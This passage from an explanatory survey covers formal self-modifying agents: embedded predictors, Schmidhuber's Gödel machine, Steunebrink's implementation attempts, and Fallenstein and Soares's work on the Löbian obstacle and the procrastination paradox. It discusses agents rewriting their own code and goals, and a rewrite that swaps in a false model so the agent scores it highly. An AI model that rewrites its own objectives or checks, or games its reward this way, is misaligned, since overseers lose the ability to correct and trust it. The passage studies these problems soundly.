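Neither result settles whether joint AIXI works. No program can compute the harmful sequence of actions, which Wyeth and Hutter chose as a worst case. They do not know whether joint AIXI would act that way, so they have shown that its predictor can fail but not that the agent does. They think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but they leave the question open.

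### The agent as part of the universe it predicts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a single distribution for actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which generates the agent's behaviour together with everything else. The agent's mixture of universes, ρ, has two parts. The self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, predicts the agent's next action, and the environment model, $\rho(e\mid ha)$, predicts the percept that follows.

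The framework offers two main ways to choose an action. An agent that plays an *embedded best response* plans all its future actions using the environment model and ignores its self-model. A *one-step planner*, such as Self-AIXI, chooses the best present action assuming that its later actions will follow its self-model.

Unlike Self-AIXI, the one-step planner can learn about the world from its own behaviour, and about itself from its percepts. Suppose the same engineers wrote the control programs for the work-or-idle machine and for the conveyor that supplies it. If the machine notices itself stopping for no reason, it has grounds to expect faults in the conveyor too. Self-AIXI can't draw this conclusion because its actions change only the weights it assigns to policies. If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, the two agents behave identically.

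A link between agent and environment can also make learning faster. The total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the true universe. Suppose the agent's policy and its environment each have a weight of $2^{-60}$ on their own, but the universe containing both has a weight of $2^{-100}$ because they share code. The limit is 100 bits for the joint predictor and 120 for one that treats the two as independent. These are upper limits, so the joint predictor need not do better in a particular universe, but it never does worse on average over all universes, weighted by the prior.

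If ρ gives the true universe a positive weight, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. This condition is stranger here than for an ordinary learner, because the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore also changes what the agent has to learn.

Reflective oracles can also meet this condition, but the paper constructs an alternative that answers questions about the predictor ρ itself. A reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to a program that never finishes, whereas the new oracle leaves such programs out of its predictions. However, all agents that use the new oracle must have the same prior, and they can ask it only a limited number of questions per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future.

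The one-step planner's convergence to optimal behaviour again depends on the "sensible off-policy" condition. The paper avoids this condition by having the agent plan more and more steps ahead as time passes. This agent eventually comes close to the best plan by its own beliefs, but the longer planning brings back much of the search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

### Can these agents represent a change to their own code?

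In all of these models, the rule that chooses the agent's actions stays fixed. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$, and no action or percept can replace that rule. It is uncertain about which fixed policy it is following.

A fixed policy can nevertheless produce the same behavior as one that changes. In the earlier machine, there is a one-in-ten chance each night that a fault permanently replaces W with I. Its actions alone would not distinguish it from a machine with a single random policy that works again with probability 0.9 after a day of work and idles forever after a day of idling. Self-AIXI can include this random policy in ζ. If Self-AIXI became convinced that it was following this policy, it would value a day's work and what follows at 3.16, the correct figure for the faulty machine. It could also account for the benefit of having a technician restore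 W.

The one-step planner can make the same forecast. Its hypotheses, like joint AIXI's, can describe the fault as an event in the universe. But joint AIXI and the embedded best response both replace the predicted actions with the best ones when they plan. They would value the machine at 6, as if it could always choose to work, and would see no use for the technician.

Even the agents that forecast the fault are not models of a faulty machine. If a fault replaced the rule, the agent's actions would no longer come from the policy in the definition, and the convergence theorems would not apply. These agents also cannot install a better program on purpose.

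Agents that are uncertain about their own policy would have little reason to improve their own programs, because their definitions put no limit on computation. Wyeth and Hutter raise this problem for reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. They consider it an excellent approach to embedded agency, but say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a program repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable.

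## Rewrites that require a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change any part of its software, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Unlike the agents that learn to predict their own behaviour, it has a limited lifetime, and every step of calculation uses up some of it, including the steps spent deciding whether to rewrite itself. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents the design as a way to formalise I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion" through self-improving machines.

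### What is in the machine's memory

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer distinguished by its software. Its state $s$ is the string of bits in its memory. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes $s$ according to a fixed rule.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| *time* | the number of the current step |
| *x* and *y* | inputs from the environment and outputs to it |
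| *p* | the program: a problem solver *e* and a proof searcher |
| *proof* | the theorems proved so far in the current attempt |
| *switchprog* | a candidate rewrite, which is a program that may overwrite *p* |
| *switchbit* | 0, until the machine commits itself to running *switchprog* |

The solver can be any program that does something useful, even if it does it poorly, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The solver and the proof searcher are both part of $p$, so a rewrite can replace either of them.

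The usual utility function is the reward the machine can expect from now until the last step of its life, $T$:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,\ Env\right]$$

$Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. The machine may know only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of possibilities. Rewards are not discounted, but a slow program gets less done before step $T$, so speed matters here, unlike in the models with named successors. A designer who cares about something else, such as the worst case, can use any other formally defined function.

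### Axioms, including a description of the program

The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designer has written into $p$. Schmidhuber groups them as follows:

- Hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the memory. One might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of computation and physical actions. One might add 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
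- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be very weak (the responses follow some computable distribution) or strong enough to predict everything.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including $p$.
- A utility axiom defines $u$.

The searcher also has the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.

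The initial-state axioms look circular, because they describe the program that contains them. A program that stored a full description of itself would seem to need extra room for the description, then a longer description to cover the extra room, and so on. Schmidhuber replies that software can include a routine that prints the software. An English sentence can do something similar:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

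An instruction can reproduce its own text by telling the reader to write some quoted words twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation. A program can reconstruct its own bits by the same method, so it doesn't need a separate copy of itself. For example, if a proof depends on bits 7 to 9 of the initial memory, the proof searcher can compute that they were 010 and add that as an axiom. It can then use the hardware axioms to derive what the memory will contain later.

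### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs small programs called *proof techniques*, which write them by using six special instructions:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result.
- *delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *set-switchprog* stores a candidate rewrite.
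- *state2theorem* reads part of the memory and adds a theorem giving its contents at that time.
- *check* tests whether the last theorem is the one the machine needs.

Every line of the proof is therefore an axiom, a valid inference or an observation, and no technique can insert a false step. The observations save work because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out its output. But they need care because reading the machine's memory also changes it. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555, after 5,555 steps of checking and reading. If the requested bits might change while the machine reads them, as the instruction pointer would, *state2theorem* adds no theorem.

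### The target theorem

Before the machine may rewrite itself, it must prove a statement of this form, for some time $t_1$ that has not yet arrived:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to this value". The left side is the case where the machine runs *switchprog* at $t_1$ and then whatever program *switchprog* leaves behind. The right side is the case where it keeps its present program, which would continue solving problems and searching for other rewrites. The theorem is that switching now yields more utility than keeping the present program.

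The time $t_1$ lies in the future because checking and switching take time. When *check* finds a target theorem, it first determines whether it can still set *switchbit* to 1 before $t_1$. If so, it sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*, which may then overwrite all of $p$. There is no other way to set the bit or to start *switchprog*.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

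Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses whether a machine should accept the first rewrite that passes a test or wait for a better one. If $u$ has a formal definition and the axioms are consistent, then once the machine has proved a target theorem, running the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short. At $t_1$ the machine can either run *switchprog* or leave the bit at 0 and keep searching. The value of continuing to search already includes every rewrite that the searcher would later find and the time needed to find it. If continuing to search were at least as good as switching, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

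The last step holds for a real machine only if the axioms used in the proof are true. Axioms can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, in which case the machine could prove a target theorem that is false.

In the theorem, "globally optimal" is also relative to what this particular searcher, using these axioms, would achieve in the time remaining. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never find, or whose benefits the axioms are too weak to establish. With a worse searcher, the machine gains less by waiting, so a mediocre rewrite can more easily count as globally optimal.

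Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ instead of >. The machine may then adopt any rewrite it can prove is no worse than carrying on, whereas Hibbard's agent stays as it is when the options are tied.

### A faster way to do the same task

Suppose a Gödel machine has one million steps left and earns 1 for each task it completes. Its solver takes 10 steps per task. The searcher finds a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and cuts the time per task to 5 steps. For simplicity, these figures include the searcher's own running time.

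Without any rewrite, the machine will complete 1,000,000 / 10 = 100,000 tasks. With this rewrite, it will complete 999,000 / 5 = 199,800. That is almost twice as many, but it doesn't prove the target theorem, because the figure of 100,000 is correct only if the present program never improves.

Suppose the unmodified searcher would find a second rewrite after another 100,000 steps. The second rewrite would also take 1,000 steps to install, and it would cut the time per task to 2 steps. Whether the machine should accept the first rewrite then depends on whether that rewrite keeps the searcher.

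| Choice now | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 100,000 |
| Install the 5-step solver and delete the searcher | 199,800 |
| Wait, then install the 2-step solver | 459,500 |
| Install the 5-step solver, keep the searcher, then install the 2-step solver | 469,000 |

The last row assumes that the first installation delays the second discovery by 1,000 steps. The first rewrite's target theorem is false if the rewrite deletes the searcher, but true if it keeps the searcher, because the machine then gains some speed at once and still finds the better solver.

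If the searcher would not find the second rewrite for more than 749,250 steps, the machine should make the first one even if doing so destroys the searcher. To prove this, the machine would have to reason about what its searcher will find and when. It could skip that reasoning if its axioms implied that no solver can do a task in fewer than 5 steps and no installation can take fewer than 1,000, because any later rewrite would then be worth less than the first.

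Schmidhuber notes that a proof need not calculate either utility, only show which is higher. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, the proof may be easy. He also describes a machine that starts with Hutter's AIXI*tl* as its solver, in a world where it can get the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. AIXI*tl* begins with an extremely long set-up phase that earns no reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

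### What the machine might change

Small rewrites will often be easier to justify than complete ones. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later. Other rewrites might change how the machine divides its time between solver and searcher, or make the solver run experiments when their expected net benefit is positive.

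The machine can even delete its searcher if the best possible behavior is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, because the rest of the software would only slow it down. This is much like accepting the Simpleton Gambit, except that the machine must first prove that the change is worth making.

A Gödel machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. A new function that assigns enormous rewards for doing nothing therefore has no special appeal. Everitt and colleagues would call the Gödel machine realistic, meaning that it evaluates the future by its current utility function and takes into account what its successor will do.

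Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware. Orseau and Ring say that the Gödel machine as currently defined cannot predict or control such effects. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as the machine. *Switchprog* cannot overwrite the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, and the hardware axioms describe one fixed processor. A second computer would be an object in the environment, so the machine could plan to build and use it only if its environment axioms described how such a computer works.

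### Searching for the proof

The simplest way to find a proof is to generate all of them in order of length, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tests proof techniques instead, because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. Each technique $w$ has a probability that falls with its length $\ell(w)$. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, the probability could be

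$$P(w)=K^{-\ell(w)}$$

In phase $i$ of the search, the searcher runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$. It gives each one $2^i P(w)$ steps, then erases the technique's temporary work and moves on. Each new phase doubles the time for the techniques already in use and adds some less probable ones.

Schmidhuber proves that this method is optimal up to a constant factor. If some technique $w$ needs at most $f(k)$ steps to prove a theorem of difficulty $k$, the search needs at most a fixed multiple of $f(k)/P(w)$ steps. The factor $1/P(w)$ does not depend on $k$, so the usual notation for computing time, $O(f(k))$, omits it.

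A constant of this kind can still be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is 10 instructions long has probability $2^{-40}$. If it needs 1,000 steps, it cannot finish until phase 50, which may take $2^{50}$ steps, or about 13 days at a billion steps per second. A technique of 20 instructions that also needs 1,000 steps cannot finish until phase 90, which could take almost 40 billion years.

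The machine with a million steps left would run out of time during phase 19, if each phase used its full allowance. It would never try a technique longer than four instructions, and a four-instruction technique would get at most eight steps. It would almost certainly never prove that the 5-step solver was worth installing.

Schmidhuber says that the constants hidden in earlier methods, such as Levin's universal search and AIXI*tl*, are typically far greater than $10^{1000}$. Those methods can never reduce them, because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and if the searcher is still in place after its first success, it can spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked. But the original searcher has to find the first proof without any such speedup. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply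 as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. He and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation when they wrote *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and they found several obstacles in the original specification. A utility function that adds up rewards over future time steps is awkward to program, *switchprog* doesn't appear in the target theorem, and it isn't obvious how to represent the environment and the rewards in memory.

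They solved these problems with *continuations*. A continuation is a data structure that lists what a program will do next, as far as anyone can tell at that point. The utility function then scores a state $s$ together with a continuation, and the target theorem compares two continuations:

$$u_{\bar s}\big(s,\ \{\text{wait until } t;\ \textit{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar s}\big(s,\ \{\textit{scheduler}\}\big)$$

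The scheduler alternates between solver and searcher, so the right-hand side again means continuing as before. Here $\bar s$ is the machine's present state, and $s$ is the state it is evaluating. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber take the utility and reward functions from $\bar s$. If they took them from $s$, the machine could justify any rewrite by giving its successor an easier goal.

However, they take the predictions about the environment from $s$, so that the machine can use the models it will have improved by then. This looks risky because, as the formula stands, a rewrite could replace the machine's model with one in which its owner always pays the maximum, and the machine would apparently score that rewrite by the false model. Hibbard's reason for keeping changes of prediction method out of an agent's ordinary choices applies here too.

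The "family" in the title refers to different ways of proving the theorem. The machine can start with a candidate rewrite and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it settles the inequality or runs out of time. Or it can generate theorems from the axioms and check whether any has the right form.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also say that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver is always harmless, because before the first rewrite it takes up a fixed share of the processor's time, perhaps 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. But the faster computer could run the solver alone. On the same hardware, a solver that would have completed 100,000 tasks completes 50,000 if the searcher takes half the time and never finds anything. They do warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program.

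The software also had to be able to inspect and change itself while running. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own programming language for this. Nesting interpreters written in the language they interpret is simpler but runs slowly. They discussed this approach further in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

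The virtual machine, called Sleight, was working by October 2013. Steunebrink described it to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight divides its operation into tiny blocks and can interrupt between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program can cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

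The reasoning part was less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, which correspond to the hardware axioms, in a form that a program running on Sleight could use. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the data does not change while they reason about it, and here the data includes the running prover. He also named a possible theoretical obstacle, Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability. The project had produced a platform for self-inspection but no machine that had proved a target theorem and rewritten itself. Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply start such a program and wait for results, and he was also working on systems that people would have to teach and test as they grew.

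### Useful rewrites without a proof

A Gödel machine misses any improvement that it cannot prove to be an improvement. More time would let it prove some of these, but it could never prove others, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove any target theorem.

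He replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is fair as a claim about proof, but programmers routinely test and adopt changes whose benefits they cannot prove, and they often gain from them. Other self-modifying systems also use tests instead of proofs.

Critics have also cited Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of cases, whereas a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. It can ignore the rewrites it cannot prove useful and use the rest. Another objection is that the theorem provers of the time needed human help with anything difficult. He replies that important proofs already relied on automated search, and that people face the same limits when a proof is hard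 to find.

### Axioms that are wrong

A proof that a rewrite will help is only as reliable as its axioms are accurate. Suppose the 5-step solver looks up one number in a table. According to the hardware axioms, the lookup takes one step, but on the real machine it takes 21, so each task takes 25 steps instead of 5. Although the proof's reasoning is valid, the machine completes 39,960 tasks after the rewrite, fewer than half of the 100,000 it would have completed with its old solver.

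Observation does not automatically correct such an error. If the machine times a table look-up, *state2theorem* adds a theorem that contradicts the hardware axioms. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite.

Schmidhuber suggests using axioms that give probabilities for what the hardware will do, which he considers more realistic because all physical hardware makes errors. An unexpected observation then contradicts the axioms only if they gave it probability zero. He makes the same reply to people who doubt that formal proof is useful in an uncertain world, arguing that the machine can prove theorems about expected reward, as researchers do. Probabilistic axioms remove the contradiction, but the designer still has to supply probabilities that are roughly right, or axioms from which the machine can learn them.

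Changes imposed from outside are harder to accommodate. In the machine that Schmidhuber describes in detail, the environment affects the memory only through inputs, and the hardware axioms cover every other change. If a rock hits the Mars rover's computer and scrambles part of $p$, the machine's proofs will not have covered the damage. If the damage reaches *check*, the machine could accept rewrites without valid proofs. Axioms for unreliable hardware could cover random faults at a known rate. Schmidhuber's general rule for how memory changes also takes the environment as an input, so in principle the axioms could describe a technician who edits the program. He does not develop this case, and the designer would have to foresee the technician to write the axioms.

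### A gate instead of a free choice

In the models with named successors, the agent can switch to any named policy at every step, and only its own judgement prevents a bad rewrite. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the initial policy to be exactly optimal. A Gödel machine can start with a poor solver because it carries on by default and rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. An agent with named successors has no such default and must name a successor at every step.

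The proof requirement guards well against the gradual decline that Tětek and colleagues describe. Their agent tolerates small losses and can adopt a policy that works for 66 days and then idles forever. A Gödel machine that already works every day, has true axioms and expects to live longer than 66 days cannot install that policy, because the target theorem would be false. Its tolerance for loss also doesn't grow from one rewrite to the next. Schmidhuber emphasises that the proof for the first rewrite must cover the value of all the later rewrites it makes possible. A machine may be unable to prove this about a successor that relies on proofs of its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

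The two approaches also differ on whether self-modification offers an advantage. With named successors, some agent that never rewrites itself can do as well as any agent that does, because only the sequence of actions counts, not the time spent computing it. Computation time does count for a Gödel machine, so a solver that takes 10 steps cannot match one that takes 5 by choosing better actions. The Gödel machine is meant for designers who don't know the best program. A designer who did could install it at the start and leave out the searcher.

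## What a proof system can show about its successor

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher through a rewrite can rewrite itself again, so to justify the first rewrite it has to show that its successor's proofs will not lead to bad rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares study this problem in a simplified version of Orseau and Ring's framework, where the agent is an ordinary part of its environment. Their agent needs a proof before it rewrites itself, and with a standard proof system it cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. But if the proof system lets it rely more on its successor's proofs, it can justify putting off an important task forever.

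### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

The agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own program, so moving an arm, rewriting the code and leaving the code alone are all choices of the same kind. The function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. The agent has a definition of this function in the language of set theory and can prove things about it without ever having to calculate it.

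The *fallback policy* gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. The *suggester* is a program that looks for something better, and its designers need not fully trust it. It returns an action together with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as the default:

$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default.

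If the proof system's theorems are true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to Ben Goertzel's goal of building an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. A harmless fallback and a strict verifier guard against destruction, while the benefits depend on the suggester.

### The case for a successor of the same design

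Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same three parts, perhaps with a better suggester. The agent's proof system is $T$ and the successor's is $T'$. The verifier will accept the successor if $T$ proves three things:

1. The value of installing the successor is the average, over what it might observe next, of the value of what it will then do. The average includes the chance that something breaks the boundary between agent and world, so that the successor never observes and acts in the normal way.
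2. If the successor took only its own default actions, the result would be at least as good as the agent's present default.
3. The successor's actual actions are at least as good as its default actions.

For example, suppose the present default is worth 0.5. After the rewrite there is a 1% chance of an accident worth 0, and otherwise the successor's default action is worth 0.6. The successor's defaults are then worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 on average, so the second premise holds. If the successor never does worse than its defaults, the rewrite is worth at least 0.594, so the agent should make it.

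The first two premises concern the world and this particular rewrite. The third concerns the successor's reasoning. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved, in $T'$, to be at least as good. The first case is trivial. In the second, the agent still has to get from "$T'$ proves that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". It therefore needs a further premise, that whatever $T'$ proves is true:

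$$T\ \vdash\ \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n)$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves", $\Box_{T'}$ means "$T'$ proves that", and $\varphi$ can be any property of numbers, including those that stand for observations and actions. The designers relied on the same premise when they argued that the verifier made their agent safe. They simply believed that the theorems of $T$ were true.

### Why the agent cannot trust its own proof system

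Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out letting the successor use the same proof system, so that $T'=T$. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If $\varphi$ is the statement 0 = 1, the premise becomes "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to "$T$ never proves that 0 = 1", which means that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ proved the premise about itself, it would prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. It would then prove every statement, and the verifier would accept any action.

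Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that it doesn't help for the agent to trust $T$ only on practical questions, such as whether one action is better than another. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves S, then S is true", then $T$ already proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves S, then S is true", and add to $T$ the axiom that S is false. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ doesn't prove S. It can also prove that it is inconsistent only if $T$ proves S, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, and therefore $T$ proves S.

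So an agent can trust its successor's proof that an action is good only if the agent can already prove that the action is good. The premise above covers every action the successor might consider, so $T$ would have to prove that each one is at least as good as the successor's default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this default would then be the worst possible policy.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The paper studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy. For example, an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete the argument for a successor that also uses ZFC.

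An agent can still approve a successor if it can work out everything the successor will do. It needs the general argument when the successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't found, and finding new proofs is one of the main reasons to want a better successor.

### Putting off a button press

Fallenstein and Soares then show what goes wrong if the agent does trust its successor completely. Suppose its only goal is to press a certain button, and it doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. Its fallback is to press.

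The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting leads to a press later. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that it will eventually press the button either way. The verifier accepts the argument that waiting is therefore as good as pressing, and the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button, a result known as the *procrastination paradox*.

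An agent that uses ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button, so it presses the button. The limitation that keeps it from approving safe rewrites also keeps it from putting off the press forever, so any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

The paradox also arises outside formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it allows almost the same procrastination. According to a comment in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum discussion, reflective oracles have this problem too. The same discussion includes the objection that it may be unreasonable to demand correct answers in decision problems that go on forever, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them.

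The objection has some force for an agent with a known last day. On that day, waiting means never pressing the button, so the agent presses it. It can wait on earlier days only because it can work out that its later self will run out of time and press it. The paradox then delays the press instead of preventing it.

### A chain of theories that runs out

Since the successor can't use the same theory, one solution is to give it a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can therefore trust a successor that uses $T_6$. The theories are all consistent if ZFC plus the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that ZFC cannot prove exists, is consistent.

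But each rewrite uses up one level, so after seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC and can't justify an eighth in this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this very satisfactory.

The shortage of levels is less serious for an agent with a limited life. A machine that runs for a million steps cannot rewrite itself more than a million times, so its designers could start it with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$. The direction of the chain is a bigger problem, because an agent can never use this method to approve a successor with a stronger theory than its own, even if it would benefit from one.

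### An endless chain for some statements

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain that never runs out. It starts from Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers. We can number all possible proofs, so that any number $n$ either is or is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theory $T_n$ is PA plus one axiom:

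$$\text{if } n \text{ is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then } T_{n+1} \text{ is consistent}$$

For any particular $n$, a mechanical check settles whether the condition holds. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every $n$, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent. Because the numbers go up instead of down, an agent can keep moving to the next theory indefinitely.

Each theory proves only that its successor is consistent, which is much weaker than proving that everything the successor proves is true. But consistency is enough for statements of the form "for every $t$, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. Suppose $T_{n+1}$ proves "the machine never catches fire", but the machine does catch fire one day. If the world is computable, $T_{n+1}$ can also prove that the machine catches fire on that day, which contradicts the first statement and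 makes $T_{n+1}$ inconsistent. An agent that knows $T_{n+1}$ is consistent can therefore conclude that the machine never catches fire.

This doesn't work for "the machine will press the button on some day". If that claim is false, checking any one day can't refute it, and a consistent theory can still prove it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found an infinite sequence in which each theory proves that *all* the next one's theorems are true. As Fallenstein notes, those theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. All the theories in Fallenstein's sequence are sound.

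The restriction allows goals other than avoiding disasters. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total discounted utility can also take the required form, if the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions with a computable total. The agent has to prove that, at every future step, the new action's score by then plus the most it could still earn is at least the default's score by then.

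Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the default earns 0.6 a day and a proposed action earns 0.5. Their discounted totals are 6 and 5, so the claim that the proposed action is at least as good is false. After 22 days we can't tell, because the proposed action could still catch up by earning the maximum of 1 every day. After 23 days, its score plus the most it could still earn is 5.44, while the default has already earned 5.47, so a finite calculation refutes the claim, as the method requires.

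Łełyk and Walsh (2025) show in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that, for any sequence of theories a program can list, PA cannot prove that every theory proves the next one consistent, unless some of the theories are inconsistent. An agent may thus be able to justify each rewrite as it comes, even though PA cannot prove that it can do so indefinitely.

An earlier theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, which the 2025 paper extends, limits the statements that an endless chain can cover. Sequences exist in which each theory proves the next one reliable about claims such as "the machine will press the button on some day". The paradox can't occur with such a sequence. If an agent waits only when it has proved that the button press will still happen, and its theory is reliable on that point, then the press does happen. So at some stage an agent must fail to find the proof and press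 the button.

No program can list an endless sequence of reliable theories in which each proves that the next is reliable about claims such as "from some day on, the machine works every day". So a designer who wants an agent to behave well permanently from some date that nobody can name in advance cannot get an unlimited series of guarantees from a single chain of theories.

### Both troubles in a Gödel machine

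Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. The Löbian obstacle then applies directly, because the machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It could switch to weaker theories, but this has the drawback already described.

The fallback also prevents the machine from proving that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. Such a proof needs an upper limit on what the machine would achieve by carrying on. But the machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out a contradiction from which its searcher could derive approval for any program, including the best one. It therefore can't rule out that carrying on would lead to the best possible result.

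This argument doesn't cover every rewrite. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the successor only presses a lever, so its value doesn't depend on any later proofs. Pressing the lever gives the maximum reward, and even a machine that approved the best program by luck could not recover the rewards it missed while waiting. Axioms that limit the reward any program can get give the machine the upper limit it needs on the value of waiting.

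The troubles affect rewrites that keep the searcher, such as the best one for the machine with a million steps left. To prove that such a rewrite is worth making, the machine must show that the searcher will not later approve a rewrite that ruins the solver.

In principle, the machine can avoid this problem if its successor has a limited life and so can only write proofs up to a certain length. Suppose the limit is 100 symbols. The machine could check every string up to that length and find every statement the successor could prove. If both use the same theory, the machine will then have proved those statements itself, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. But with an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are about 10¹²⁰ strings to check. The check is also much longer than 100 symbols, so the successor could not repeat it for a successor as capable as itself.

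Steunebrink, who had tried to build a Gödel machine, later objected to relying on proof. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he worries that this puts too much responsibility on designers and too much faith in the proof. Designers can't fully describe the environment or foresee where the agent will end up, and a proof may not apply in circumstances they didn't expect. His objection suggests that much of the problem would remain even if the Löbian obstacle were removed.

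### Trust based on probabilities

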